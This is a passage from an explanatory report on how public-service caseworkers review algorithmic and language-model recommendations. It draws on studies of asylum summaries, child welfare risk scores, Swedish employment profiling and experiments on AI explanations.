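The search tool may have saved more time partly because its results are easier to verify. Caseworkers have to open the full country note anyway, and the tool helps them find it. Yet only 54% of those surveyed said they would keep using it, against 65% for the summarising tool, and some saw no benefit over searching the notes directly.

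### The asylum tools after the pilots

The search tool has been in use since at least November 2025, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The Home Office planned to introduce the summarising tool in January 2026 but missed that date. When an MP asked about error rates in April, the minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% and said the tool was not yet in operation.

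It started on 27 April 2026. In a second answer the next day, Norris addressed how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. He said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that the department was still setting out how it would handle evaluation and feedback. He did not mention specialists who review each summary first. If that review ended with the pilot, caseworkers now have to do it themselves, and the 23 minutes did not include that work. Language models have improved since 2024, so the share of bad summaries may well be lower now, but the department has given no newer figure.

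The Open Rights Group opinion points out that the public does not know how the specialists measured accuracy, or whether the model had invented facts or only summarised badly. It also objects that caseworkers cannot check a summary against the transcript.

The duty to read everything protects applicants, but it makes the time saving harder to explain. A caseworker who reads both the whole transcript and a summary reads more than before. She could still save time if the summary reminds her of a case she last saw weeks ago, and users in the pilot did describe it as a refresher. Or some of them may have read the transcript less closely. Self-reported times are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

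### Data entry and repair work

Nevada's model works from a transcript produced by software, and the Home Office's from existing documents. But many scoring systems need someone to type in the facts first. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe this work at a private non-profit agency in the American Midwest that looks after foster children for the state. In a two-year study, they observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

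The state requires the agency to use an algorithm based on a 104-item questionnaire about a child's needs and strengths. Caseworkers fill it in with information from the foster parents within 30 days of a child's arrival or move to a new home, and again every six months. The algorithm then recommends mental health services and a level of foster care, and calculates how much the foster parents receive. A caseworker has about 20 cases, which means at least 40 questionnaires and 4,160 answers a year if each case involves one child. If each answer took 20 seconds, entering them would take about three working days, not counting the conversations with foster parents.

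Caseworkers also spent time making up for the algorithm's failures, which Saxena and Guha call repair work. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to look after the child. The questionnaire covered only the past 30 days and couldn't account for a crisis everybody knew was coming, so staff edited the scores in advance. They also raised scores to get foster parents more money, because good homes were scarce and another move would harm the child. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no room, they changed the scores to match an available placement.

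A caseworker who alters the inputs until the recommendation is acceptable can then accept it, so a supervisor's count of overrides misses this work. The changes also make the scores less reliable for the next person who checks them. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to adjust the scores without raising suspicion, and because most case managers leave within two years, there is always someone new learning to do it.

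Saxena and Guha's study of one agency shows that this work exists, but they did not measure how many hours it takes. They also found that a tool can add work that staff value. The agency had developed its own scoring tool to track how a family copes with trauma, and staff discussed the scores in special meetings with experienced colleagues. This took continuing training and a good deal of money. One supervisor said she found those conversations the most useful, and new caseworkers received supervision they might otherwise have lacked.

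Nevada's system also creates work that the formula leaves out. Staff tested drafts against old appeals, and a committee was due to meet weekly while Google's model was being adjusted and quarterly afterwards. Every disagreement between referee and model is also supposed to lead to an investigation. A complete formula would include the minutes of data entry per case and each case's share of the time spent on testing, supervision and repair. In an office with few cases, that share could be longer than the check itself.

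### Telling whether the workload has changed

An employer can cut the time each case takes and still increase each person's workload. A Nevada referee who takes 180 minutes to write a decision by hand can write two or three in a 480-minute day. If checking and redoing decisions takes 48 minutes per case, the effect on the referee depends on how many cases the employer now requires.

| Cases per day | Time needed | Effect on the referee |
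|---|---|---|
| 8 | 384 minutes | The workload has fallen by a fifth |
| 10 | 480 minutes | The day is as long as before, but consists mostly of checking |
| 12 | 576 minutes | The workload has risen by a fifth, and the referee must work longer or check less |

At ten cases a day, the department gets nearly four times as many decisions from the same staff, which benefits people who are waiting for money. But the referee is now responsible for ten decisions a day instead of two or three, and writes only one of them. This may be more tiring even though the hours are the same.

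To find out which row applies, an employer has to count the time of everyone involved, because moving 20 minutes of work from a caseworker to a specialist does not reduce the total. The count includes the Home Office's specialists, colleagues who correct data, supervisors who look into discrepancies and officials who deal with complaints.

The cases must also be comparable. If an office starts settling simple claims automatically, the claims left for reviewers will be harder, and the average time per case may rise even though the tool helps with each one. The average can also fall without any help from the tool if the office first uses it on easy cases. The most reliable way to avoid both problems is to choose at random which cases get a draft and group the results by how long similar cases used to take.

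Employers need to track checking times for longer than the eight weeks of a pilot phase. The times will probably fall as reviewers gain experience, partly because they become more skilled. But Skip Daly, a Nevada senator who opposes the tool, told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." An employer can't tell from a log of minutes whether reviewers have become more skilled or less careful, so it also needs an independent test of whether they still find the errors.

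Nevada's lawmakers can ask for such figures when their next session opens on 1 February 2027. Neal has said she will call for an audit if agencies report that everything is fine. Auditors could start with the times at which referees open and sign each draft, sorted by the length of the hearing.

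## What a reviewer can find out about a system they do not understand

More time helps reviewers only if they have something to compare the recommendation with. A counsellor with half an hour still can't check "low chance of work" if the screen shows nothing else. Sweden's employment service, for example, gives its counsellors a category but no score. How much more a reviewer could learn depends on why the system is opaque.

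### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

Secrecy often begins when an agency buys a system. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) note in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* that most welfare agencies lack the resources to build AI tools and often buy them from private companies, sometimes under restrictive contracts. An employer can require access to documentation and test results in the contract, but it loses most of its leverage once it has signed. If the office itself is withholding the method, it can disclose it. It may fear that staff will manipulate the system, as the foster-care workers did when they adjusted questionnaire answers, but it can list the facts that count without publishing their exact weights.

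An employer can remove complexity only by choosing a simpler system. The analysis behind a tool for screening reports of possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covered nearly 77,000 referrals and 800 items of administrative data, more than anyone can weigh in their head (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), a theoretical paper on regulating algorithms, argues that insisting on fully transparent, simple models has a major drawback. An overseer can do better with a complex model and an explanation focused on where her goals differ from the builder's. If she worries that the software flags too many innocent people, she needs the number of false flags more than a general description of the method.

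When reviewers do not understand a system, lack of training is the cause an employer can remove completely, though this takes some staff time. A counsellor can learn in an afternoon which jobseekers the software compares and over what period, but training cannot teach him facts that the supplier keeps secret.

### What each step of a check requires

Reviewers can do most of their job without knowing how a model works if they know its track record, its inputs and what it leaves out.

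| Step | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Reading the recommendation | What it predicts or summarises, for whom and over what period |
| Checking the inputs | Which facts the system used and where they came from |
| Forming a view | What the system leaves out |
| Accepting or overriding | How often it has been wrong in similar cases, in each direction |
| Recording reasons | Which facts of the case support the decision |
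| Answering for the result | A general account of the method, which the office can prepare once for everyone |

The Allegheny tool shows why the first row matters. Its original version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would remove the child from home. The county later dropped the prediction of repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A call screener who takes a high score from the current version to mean "this child is being abused" is misreading a prediction of removal. She can avoid that mistake without knowing any statistics.

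A track record is useful only if it fits the decision being checked. Suppose an office uses software to sort 1,000 jobseekers, and it rates 200 of them "low chance". Of those 200, 80 find work within six months, while 100 of the other 800 do not. The supplier can truthfully say that the software sorted 82% of people correctly. But a counsellor checking a "low chance" rating needs to know that four in ten people with that rating found work.

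### What caseworkers say they lack

Caseworkers have asked for this kind of information for years. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) reports that those who used algorithms daily stressed the need to explain them to each other and to policymakers. Only one study in the review consulted child welfare workers about their concerns and needs.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers who used the Allegheny tool. How much workers relied on a score depended partly on what they knew about the family that the model did not capture, and partly on what they believed about the tool. They had received little information about it, so they formed those beliefs largely by watching which scores it gave. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it can mislead them because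 they remember the striking cases and seldom hear what became of the children whose cases they closed.

Kawakami and Sivaraman (2022) point out in a follow-up that designers in such fields cannot assume the available data are sufficient for the best decision. A caseworker therefore needs to know what data are missing, even if the model uses the data it has perfectly.

Later research, summarised by Moon and colleagues, found that homelessness caseworkers wanted a different kind of tool, one that finds and condenses information in long case notes. Such a tool leaves the judgement to the caseworker and can show where each fact came from, so it is easier to check than a risk score. It can still be wrong, and Moon and colleagues measured how often.

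### A language model and 6,031 case notes

The researchers worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about staying involved with some families for too long. Most families have a service plan with agreed activities, such as anger management or treatment for drug use. The researchers had a language model read caseworkers' notes and mark whether each one showed work on the plan. The 6,031 notes came from 100 cases with a plan. Moon also labelled them all by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency on the ambiguous ones.

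| Length of case | Agreement with hand labels | Irrelevant notes marked as work on the plan | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model was a small version of Llama 3.1, chosen because it runs on an agency's own computers, so confidential notes stay there. Current leading models are far stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes. The more useful finding is that the model gave more false signs of progress in the longest cases than in short ones, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show. The longest cases had about 124 notes each, or some 30,000 words. These take around two hours to read, so caseworkers have the most reason to rely on a summary in these cases.

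A caseworker could immediately understand the causes of many of the errors. The model counted general mentions of "support" or "safety" as work on the plan, although these words have narrower meanings in child welfare. It failed to connect a hospital's acronym or a "Form 1", a mental health term, with a plan for treatment. A one-page list of such weaknesses would help a reviewer more than an explanation of how language models work.

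In other cases there was no agreed right answer. Under one plan, the agency was supposed to put separated parents in touch with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating. Co-authors from the agency thought managers might not count this as work on the plan, but said caseworkers often help families in ways outside their official duties. A reviewer who sees an accuracy figure should ask who decided what was correct. Plans also went out of date. If a parent is under house arrest, case notes may no longer mention the family visits that the plan called for, and a model that compares the notes with the old plan will miss what now matters.

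### Experiments with written reasons

Suppliers often present written reasons as the solution to opacity. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested such reasons on 228 people who screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Each person worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, or that recommendation with its reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes per entry. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation, including decisions made without seeing it.

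| AI's recommendation | Without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on criteria of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation itself had a much larger effect than the reasons given for it. Reasons added two points overall, but about twelve when the AI rejected an entry on a matter of judgement. Experts and novices responded similarly.

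Agreement alone doesn't show whether people were right to follow the AI. A conference version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that AI recommendations improved screening with or without written reasons, but that adding reasons brought no further gain in quality. In the newest version, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, bare recommendations improved decisions but written reasons did not, because screeners who read them rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. Wright calls the participants experienced evaluators, but 156 of the 228 were non-experts, mostly undergraduates. A caseworker with a full file and an hour to read it might use the reasons better.

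Some screeners used the AI's reasons well. When the AI gave factual reasons for rejecting an entry, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override it. They could check the entry for a reason such as "the team has no prototype", but had little to look up for "the idea is not original enough". Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a related experiment in which people accepted the AI's answer on a reading task where checking its explanation was as much work as doing the task. Reasons help most when checking them takes less effort than starting again, which is why page references would have been useful in the Home Office's asylum summaries.

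Written reasons can also draw attention away from the evidence. In the eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who received explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They liked the explanations but did not accept significantly more or less of the advice. In a larger experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasons made people rely more on predictions, whether right or wrong, without meaningfully improving accuracy.

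The reasons a language model gives are not a record of how it reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that even the reasoning traces some models write before answering do not faithfully represent the underlying computation. A reviewer should treat written reasons as claims to verify. Questioning the system further is not an independent check. Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote a study of GPT-4, told MIT Sloan that such systems are prone to "escalating persuasion when challenged".

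### Displayed uncertainty

A system can also show how likely its answer is to be right. In experiments by Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus, people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a probability, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The researchers' August 2026 revision of their paper reports that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Showing a probability is therefore promising but unproven, and people who saw one still missed most of the mistakes.

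The probability also has to match how often the system is right. Lane and colleagues warn that GPT-4's confidence scores in their study were not true probabilities. An office can check a system by collecting the answers to which it gave a probability of 80% and counting how many were right. If the share is closer to 60%, the probability will mislead reviewers.

Most systems leave out another kind of uncertainty, which comes from the choice of model. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied it using 19,545 applications at a highly selective American university. They built two models in the same way from slightly different past data. The models predicted applicants' chances of admission about equally well, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73.2% of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score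 from one model, chosen at random.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%. Chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.21). The officers had essays and recommendation letters that the model had not used or could not fully capture, and the university used the scores only to help decide which applications to read first or more closely. A score may have little influence on people who have plenty of independent evidence. Still, the margin of error allows for an effect of about one percentage point, a quarter of the 4% rate.

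The experiment shows that an equally good model would often have given the same person a different score. A reviewer who knows this will give little weight to the difference between a 6 and a 7, and an office could make this uncertainty clear by displaying a range. The officers saw only one score, so the experiment does not show what they would have done if they had known that another model disagreed.

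### Training and the errors staff find

Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of a training course because it can rise while their accuracy stays the same. An employer should count both the errors staff find and the correct recommendations they reject, before and after the course, since a reviewer who rejects everything will find every error.

Professional training in a subject does not seem to protect people from being steered by an AI system. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analysed data with the help of an AI agent. Four of the analytical choices had two defensible options each, and a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Because both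 options were defensible, this is evidence of deference rather than of missed errors.

Lane and colleagues gave all their screeners a short training session and a practice quiz. The quiz used the version without AI, so nobody practised disagreeing with the AI's recommendations. Training could include old cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong, and then show each reviewer which errors they missed. Reviewers would learn where that particular system fails, which a general course on AI can't teach.

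Some people may also prefer not to know how an AI reaches its predictions. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would fail to repay. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions but avoided explanations that might show that the AI penalized women or non-white borrowers. A reviewer with a daily target may have a similar reason to leave a warning unopened, so an office should put important facts on the main screen.

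### Answering for what one cannot explain

One view is that nobody can answer for a decision they cannot explain. A claimant who loses a benefit needs a reason she can contest, and "the system gave you a 3" does not give her one. Price (2025), in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, takes this position where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, but accepts that people might give up some understanding for better performance in other areas, such as many medical systems.

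Officials have long relied on reports they could not reconstruct. A housing officer who closes a building on an engineer's advice checks that the engineer is qualified, that the inspection covered the right building and that the cracks described are visible, but does not redo the calculations. An office can measure a model's record over thousands of cases, which it can rarely do for an engineer. Reviewers can also notice errors without knowing how a score was produced. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the one displayed was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

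The comparison has limits, because the engineer visited the building, can answer questions about it and may lose her licence if she was careless. Another engineer can also read her report and find any mistakes, but a reviewer cannot check a secret model this way.

How much a reviewer needs to know about a model depends largely on whether the decision can be justified without its score. A counsellor who refuses a jobseeker a forklift course because she already has the licence can explain the refusal fully without knowing anything about the model. If his only ground is her "low chance of work", he has to defend the prediction itself, which he can do only if the office gives him the facts about it. Without those facts, the objection that he is signing for a reason he cannot give is sound.

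A supervisor cannot tell from a well-written justification whether an official understood the decision, because the official may have taken the reasons from the system. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

### Facts a reviewer can reasonably demand

*LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of language models, says that a substantive review requires evidence, information about uncertainty, source citations and clear criteria. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks employers whether reviewers can correct errors such as a misread application, and whether a third party's model wrote the explanations. Few of these items require access to the code. A reviewer can reasonably ask for:

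- what the recommendation predicts or summarises, for which people and over what period;
- the facts the system used in this case, with their dates and sources;
- the kinds of relevant information it never receives;
- how often it is wrong in cases like this one, in each direction, and who judged that;
- how close the case is to a cut-off point, and how much an equally good model might differ;
- a page reference for every factual claim in a summary or draft;
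- whether the displayed reasons come from the calculation itself or from a language model that wrote them afterwards;
- which parts of the result the reviewer may change, and whom to ask when something looks wrong.

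## When to follow the recommendation and when to depart from it

An acceptance rate measures only how often officials follow recommendations. To judge whether their overrides improve decisions, researchers have to find out what happened to the people concerned. This is difficult because nobody can see how a case would have gone under the other decision.

### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

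*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction along with evidence that contradicted it, and were told that the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Automation bias would lead more participants to follow the algorithm than the expert, but no such difference appeared in any of the three experiments.

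These experiments make it less likely that officials defer to machines in particular, but they leave open whether officials defer too much to advice in general. Someone who accepts all confident advice without thinking would treat the algorithm and the expert alike, and the test would count this as no automation bias.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person. They found it among the 904 members of the public, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not among the civil servants. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could fade.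 A counsellor who already believes that older workers are hard to place may still accept "low chance of work" for a 52-year-old too quickly.

*From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) reports interviews with 13 practitioners in children's services in the US and UK about three decision tools. Nine said they combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, and very few simply deferred to it. The practitioners were describing their own behaviour, and two of the four workplaces were not yet using their tool routinely.

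In one of the invented cases Snow also gave practitioners, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance, but the week before, staff had wrongly closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several practitioners said they would now be more cautious. Snow counts this as bias, partly because they said they were worried, and found some form of bias in seven of the nine who combined the tool with their own judgement. Their caution is easier to defend than that suggests, because if the tool has just missed abuse in a very similar case, it may lack the same information again. A reviewer in that position should find out why the tool missed it.

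### What caseworkers do with a score

Recordings of real meetings are better evidence than interviews. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate, spending about 12 minutes on each. For some reports, chosen through random assignment, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. They discussed the report before opening the score.

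When a score agreed with the team's view, the team moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but found the middle of the scale useless. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

A score in the middle of this scale, however, means a chance of removal well below 50%. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and even a score of 20 meant only 35%. One team seemed to treat an 8 as inconclusive, although it meant removal was very unlikely. The screen showed the percentages, but the caseworkers discussed only the scores.

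When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually dismissed the difference by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to a single risk factor, or that it lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. For example, the tool did not receive the current report, so its score could not reflect an injury the child had just suffered. Other objections were guesses. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

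Only two decisions changed because of a score. Both scores were high (16 and 20), and both changes were towards more intervention. The researchers found no clear statistical association between the scores and the decisions. This could mean that the teams ignored useful information, or that the current report usually mattered more than the history. The recordings are not enough to determine which, because they do not cover what later happened to the children. They also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool.

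Experience seems to affect how closely people follow a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had screened reports before the tool was introduced. The senior workers were also far more likely to send a report for investigation, but neither difference shows which group was right.

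### The Swedish employment service

The most detailed test of whether overrides help comes from Sweden. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions made in 2022 by 892 caseworkers at the public employment service. In each case, the caseworker decided whether a jobseeker should look for work alone or join a support programme, such as coaching, training or a language course.

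The system used 26 inputs, including age, education, earlier periods of unemployment and facts about the person's postcode area. It scored the person's chance of finding work within six months and used the score to recommend independent search, job search assistance or intensive support. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score.

The system was weak. By the agency's own count, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on postcode data because it had little information about individuals. Its training records were also poor. When staff checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes of a job or course missing from the register.

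Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the recommendation, and Rambjer's data contain no such moves. They had to give a written reason to move someone out of it. In other cases, they could decide for themselves. The table shows how often the final decision differed from the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Decisions | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
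| Search alone | 118,618 | 9% |
| Join a support programme | 12,087 | 54% |
| All | 130,705 | 13.5% |

Caseworkers accepted about 86% of recommendations overall. They nearly always agreed that a person could search alone, but rejected more than half of the recommendations for support. Some of these rejections may not have been deliberate. Rambjer had no direct record of most decisions and generally inferred them from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. If a jobseeker found work while waiting for a course to begin, the recommendation could be recorded as overridden.

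Caseworkers overrode the system most often when the hidden score was close to the cut-off. Around that point, the recommendation had no visible effect on their decisions. They apparently recognised borderline cases without seeing the score.

### Comparing caseworkers with strict adherence

Caseworkers override recommendations for reasons that also affect a jobseeker's chance of finding work, so simply comparing people who did and did not get an override would be misleading. Sweden's booking system allows a better comparison, because jobseekers choose a free time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker will take it. Each caseworker therefore sees a nearly random mix of people. If one caseworker's jobseekers do better than another's, the likely cause is the caseworkers' decisions.

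Rambjer first tested how well caseworkers targeted help by need. If a caseworker sends the people with the worst prospects to a programme, those left to search alone should find work fairly easily. Rambjer therefore measured the share of this group who found full-time work within six months. The share has to be compared at the same number of programme places, since a caseworker who leaves fewer people to search alone can pick only those with the best prospects.

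Nobody can observe how people who joined a programme would have done without it, so Rambjer estimates this from differences between caseworkers. Suppose that, among the jobseekers whom the system would leave to search alone, some caseworkers leave 80% alone and 60% of those find work, while other caseworkers leave 90% alone and 58% of those find work. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 56% for the whole group. Rambjer repeated this for many cut-offs to estimate the system's results if it left the same share of jobseekers alone as each caseworker did. The method assumes that the line is roughly straight, and a cautious calculation without that assumption gave a range too wide to be of much use.

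Among the people caseworkers left to search alone, the share who found full-time work was 1.3 percentage points lower than among those the system would have chosen. One caseworker in five did better than the system, and about 71% did better than random assignment would have done.

The agency had also made its own system worse by deciding who got support with cut-offs that varied with the length of unemployment. These cut-offs favoured people who had been out of work longer over newly unemployed people with poor prospects. Only about 5% of caseworkers did better than the original score used without the cut-offs.

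A second test measured employment among all jobseekers, including those in programmes. Jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker with an average override rate were an estimated 1.4 percentage points less likely to have full-time work within six months than if the caseworker had always followed the recommendation. After twelve months the estimated effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant, although earnings over the year were still about 3% lower. Rambjer could not tell whether the harm came from overrides that gave people support or from those that withheld it.

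### Aims the Swedish model did not predict

These results do not show that caseworkers should have followed every recommendation. The system predicted who would struggle to find work, but the agency also wanted the programmes to increase employment, which requires knowing who would benefit from them.

Suppose two jobseekers are competing for one place on a course. The first has a 20% chance of finding work without the course and 22% with it, and the second has 45% without it and 65% with it. The first person needs help more, but the course would help the second more. An official cannot choose between them using only a prediction of who will struggle, even a perfect one. Rambjer shows that ranking people by need also produces the most employment only if the benefit of a programme falls steadily as a person's own chances rise.

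A caseworker who sends the second person on the course scores worse on need but should score better on employment. On average, the Swedish caseworkers scored worse on both, at least for the first six months. They may have misjudged who would benefit. Some training may also take more than a year to help people find work, and the study could not follow people long enough to find out.

Caseworkers also overrode recommendations to make access fairer. The system recommended support for 16% of immigrants and 7% of natives, a larger gap than the two groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap, mainly by giving more natives a place, and the final shares were 15% and 13%. Rambjer found that the overrides lowered natives' employment but found no clear effect for immigrants. Whether the more equal access was worth that loss is a political question.

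The written reasons are especially useful. They cover people the system recommended for job search assistance but whom a caseworker left to search alone.

| Reason for the override | Jobseekers | Full-time work within six months, compared with an average of 55.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Has a good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
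| Already gets help from a body financed by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32 points lower |

Caseworkers who cited a definite fact about a job were usually right that the jobseeker could manage alone. Those who relied on their own estimate did somewhat better than average. When caseworkers gave way to a jobseeker who did not want the programme, that person seldom found work, though the figures can't show whether the programme would have helped.

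The agency's own criteria excluded people from programmes if they sat on a company board or already received help, and also excluded most people who had work or would soon start a job. About three-quarters of the overrides in the table were therefore based on eligibility. A caseworker who turned away a company board member made the targeting figure worse by applying the agency's policy. The table covers only a minority of all overrides, because caseworkers did not have to give reasons for the rest.

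The agency replaced the system in April 2023. The new version classifies 74.9% of outcomes correctly by the agency's count, shows caseworkers which factors mattered most, and lets them override any recommendation without approval. Caseworkers are less likely to improve on the recommendations of a more accurate system, but seeing the main factors gives them a better chance of noticing what is missing. Rambjer's figures describe the old system, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

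### Child protection and the value of a second source

The evidence for human judgement is stronger in child protection. A technical fault led the Allegheny County tool to miscalculate some inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the scores that were wrong. Call screeners did not need to know about the fault, because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Many of the errors were small, however, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would cope with a badly broken tool.

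In 2022, Cheng and colleagues found that child welfare workers reduced racial disparities in algorithmic decisions. Eiermann and colleagues point out that this study used interviews in which workers looked back on their decisions, and people may remember their reasons as better than they were.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a randomly selected group of the 4,681 children in the trial, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal. The score summarised the family's history, most of which staff could already look up. As in Douglas County, it did not take the current allegation into account.

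Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries, a drop of about 0.03 per child from 0.17. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), but the difference in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was just significant (p = 0.046). The total number of investigations did not rise.

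The teams achieved this without investigating high-scoring children more often. They chose different families to investigate at every level of risk. Their notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, they paid more attention to recent changes at home. State law also limited how far they could follow a score. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and a long history did not justify an investigation if the new allegation fell short of abuse or neglect.

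The trial compared people who had a score with people who did not. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law did not allow one. Grimon and Mills estimate that people with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate relies on modelling and is weaker evidence than the trial's direct comparison.

The score may also have corrected some human errors. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores, but with it they investigated both groups at about the same rate. The size of the change is very uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, and one of the groups compared may have had as few as 23.

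However, a broader study of more than a million maltreatment investigations in 121 US counties found that risk tools did not make later confirmed maltreatment less likely (Eiermann 2024). Its measure depends on what agencies investigate and confirm, whereas the trial used hospital records. Grimon and Mills also found no significant change in repeat reports. Agency records may miss an improvement that hospital records show, or the tool may have worked better in the trial's county than elsewhere.

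Information probably explains much of the difference from Sweden. The Colorado teams had an allegation to consider, and they knew the tool had never received it. Swedish caseworkers met jobseekers remotely, and much of what they learned about age, education and work history was already among their tool's 26 inputs. The Colorado workers also decided in groups, so colleagues could challenge a weak reason.

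It may also matter when officials see the score. In the trial, a team heard the allegation, saw the score and then deliberated. In Douglas County, caseworkers had already reached a view when they opened the score, and they mostly defended that view. Looking at the evidence first probably works best if officials keep the decision open until they have seen the recommendation.

### Overrides as a limited budget

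An official may be able to override only a limited number of recommendations, because places in the better service run out or managers object. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who may override a standing rule only a fixed number of times. The rule gives help to the person in greatest need, and the caseworker can see when someone else would benefit more.

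The caseworker should use an override now if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping it. With τ cases left, including this one, and k overrides left, that value is:

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here V is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining cases. The formula compares V when k overrides remain with V when k − 1 remain.

A caseworker with two cases and one override should use it on the first case only if the gain there is greater than the average gain from the second. Suppose that in one office an override would gain nothing in half of all cases, 2 units in a quarter and 10 in a quarter. The average is 3, so she should pass up a gain of 2 on the first case and use the override there only for a gain of 10, which happens 25% of the time. In another office, an override would gain nothing in half of all cases and 6 units in the other half. The average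 is still 3, but she should take a gain of 6 on the first case, so she uses the override there 50% of the time. Multiplying all the gains by a hundred would not change these percentages, because they depend on how unevenly the gains are spread. An office with rare emergencies should therefore expect its staff to save overrides for them.

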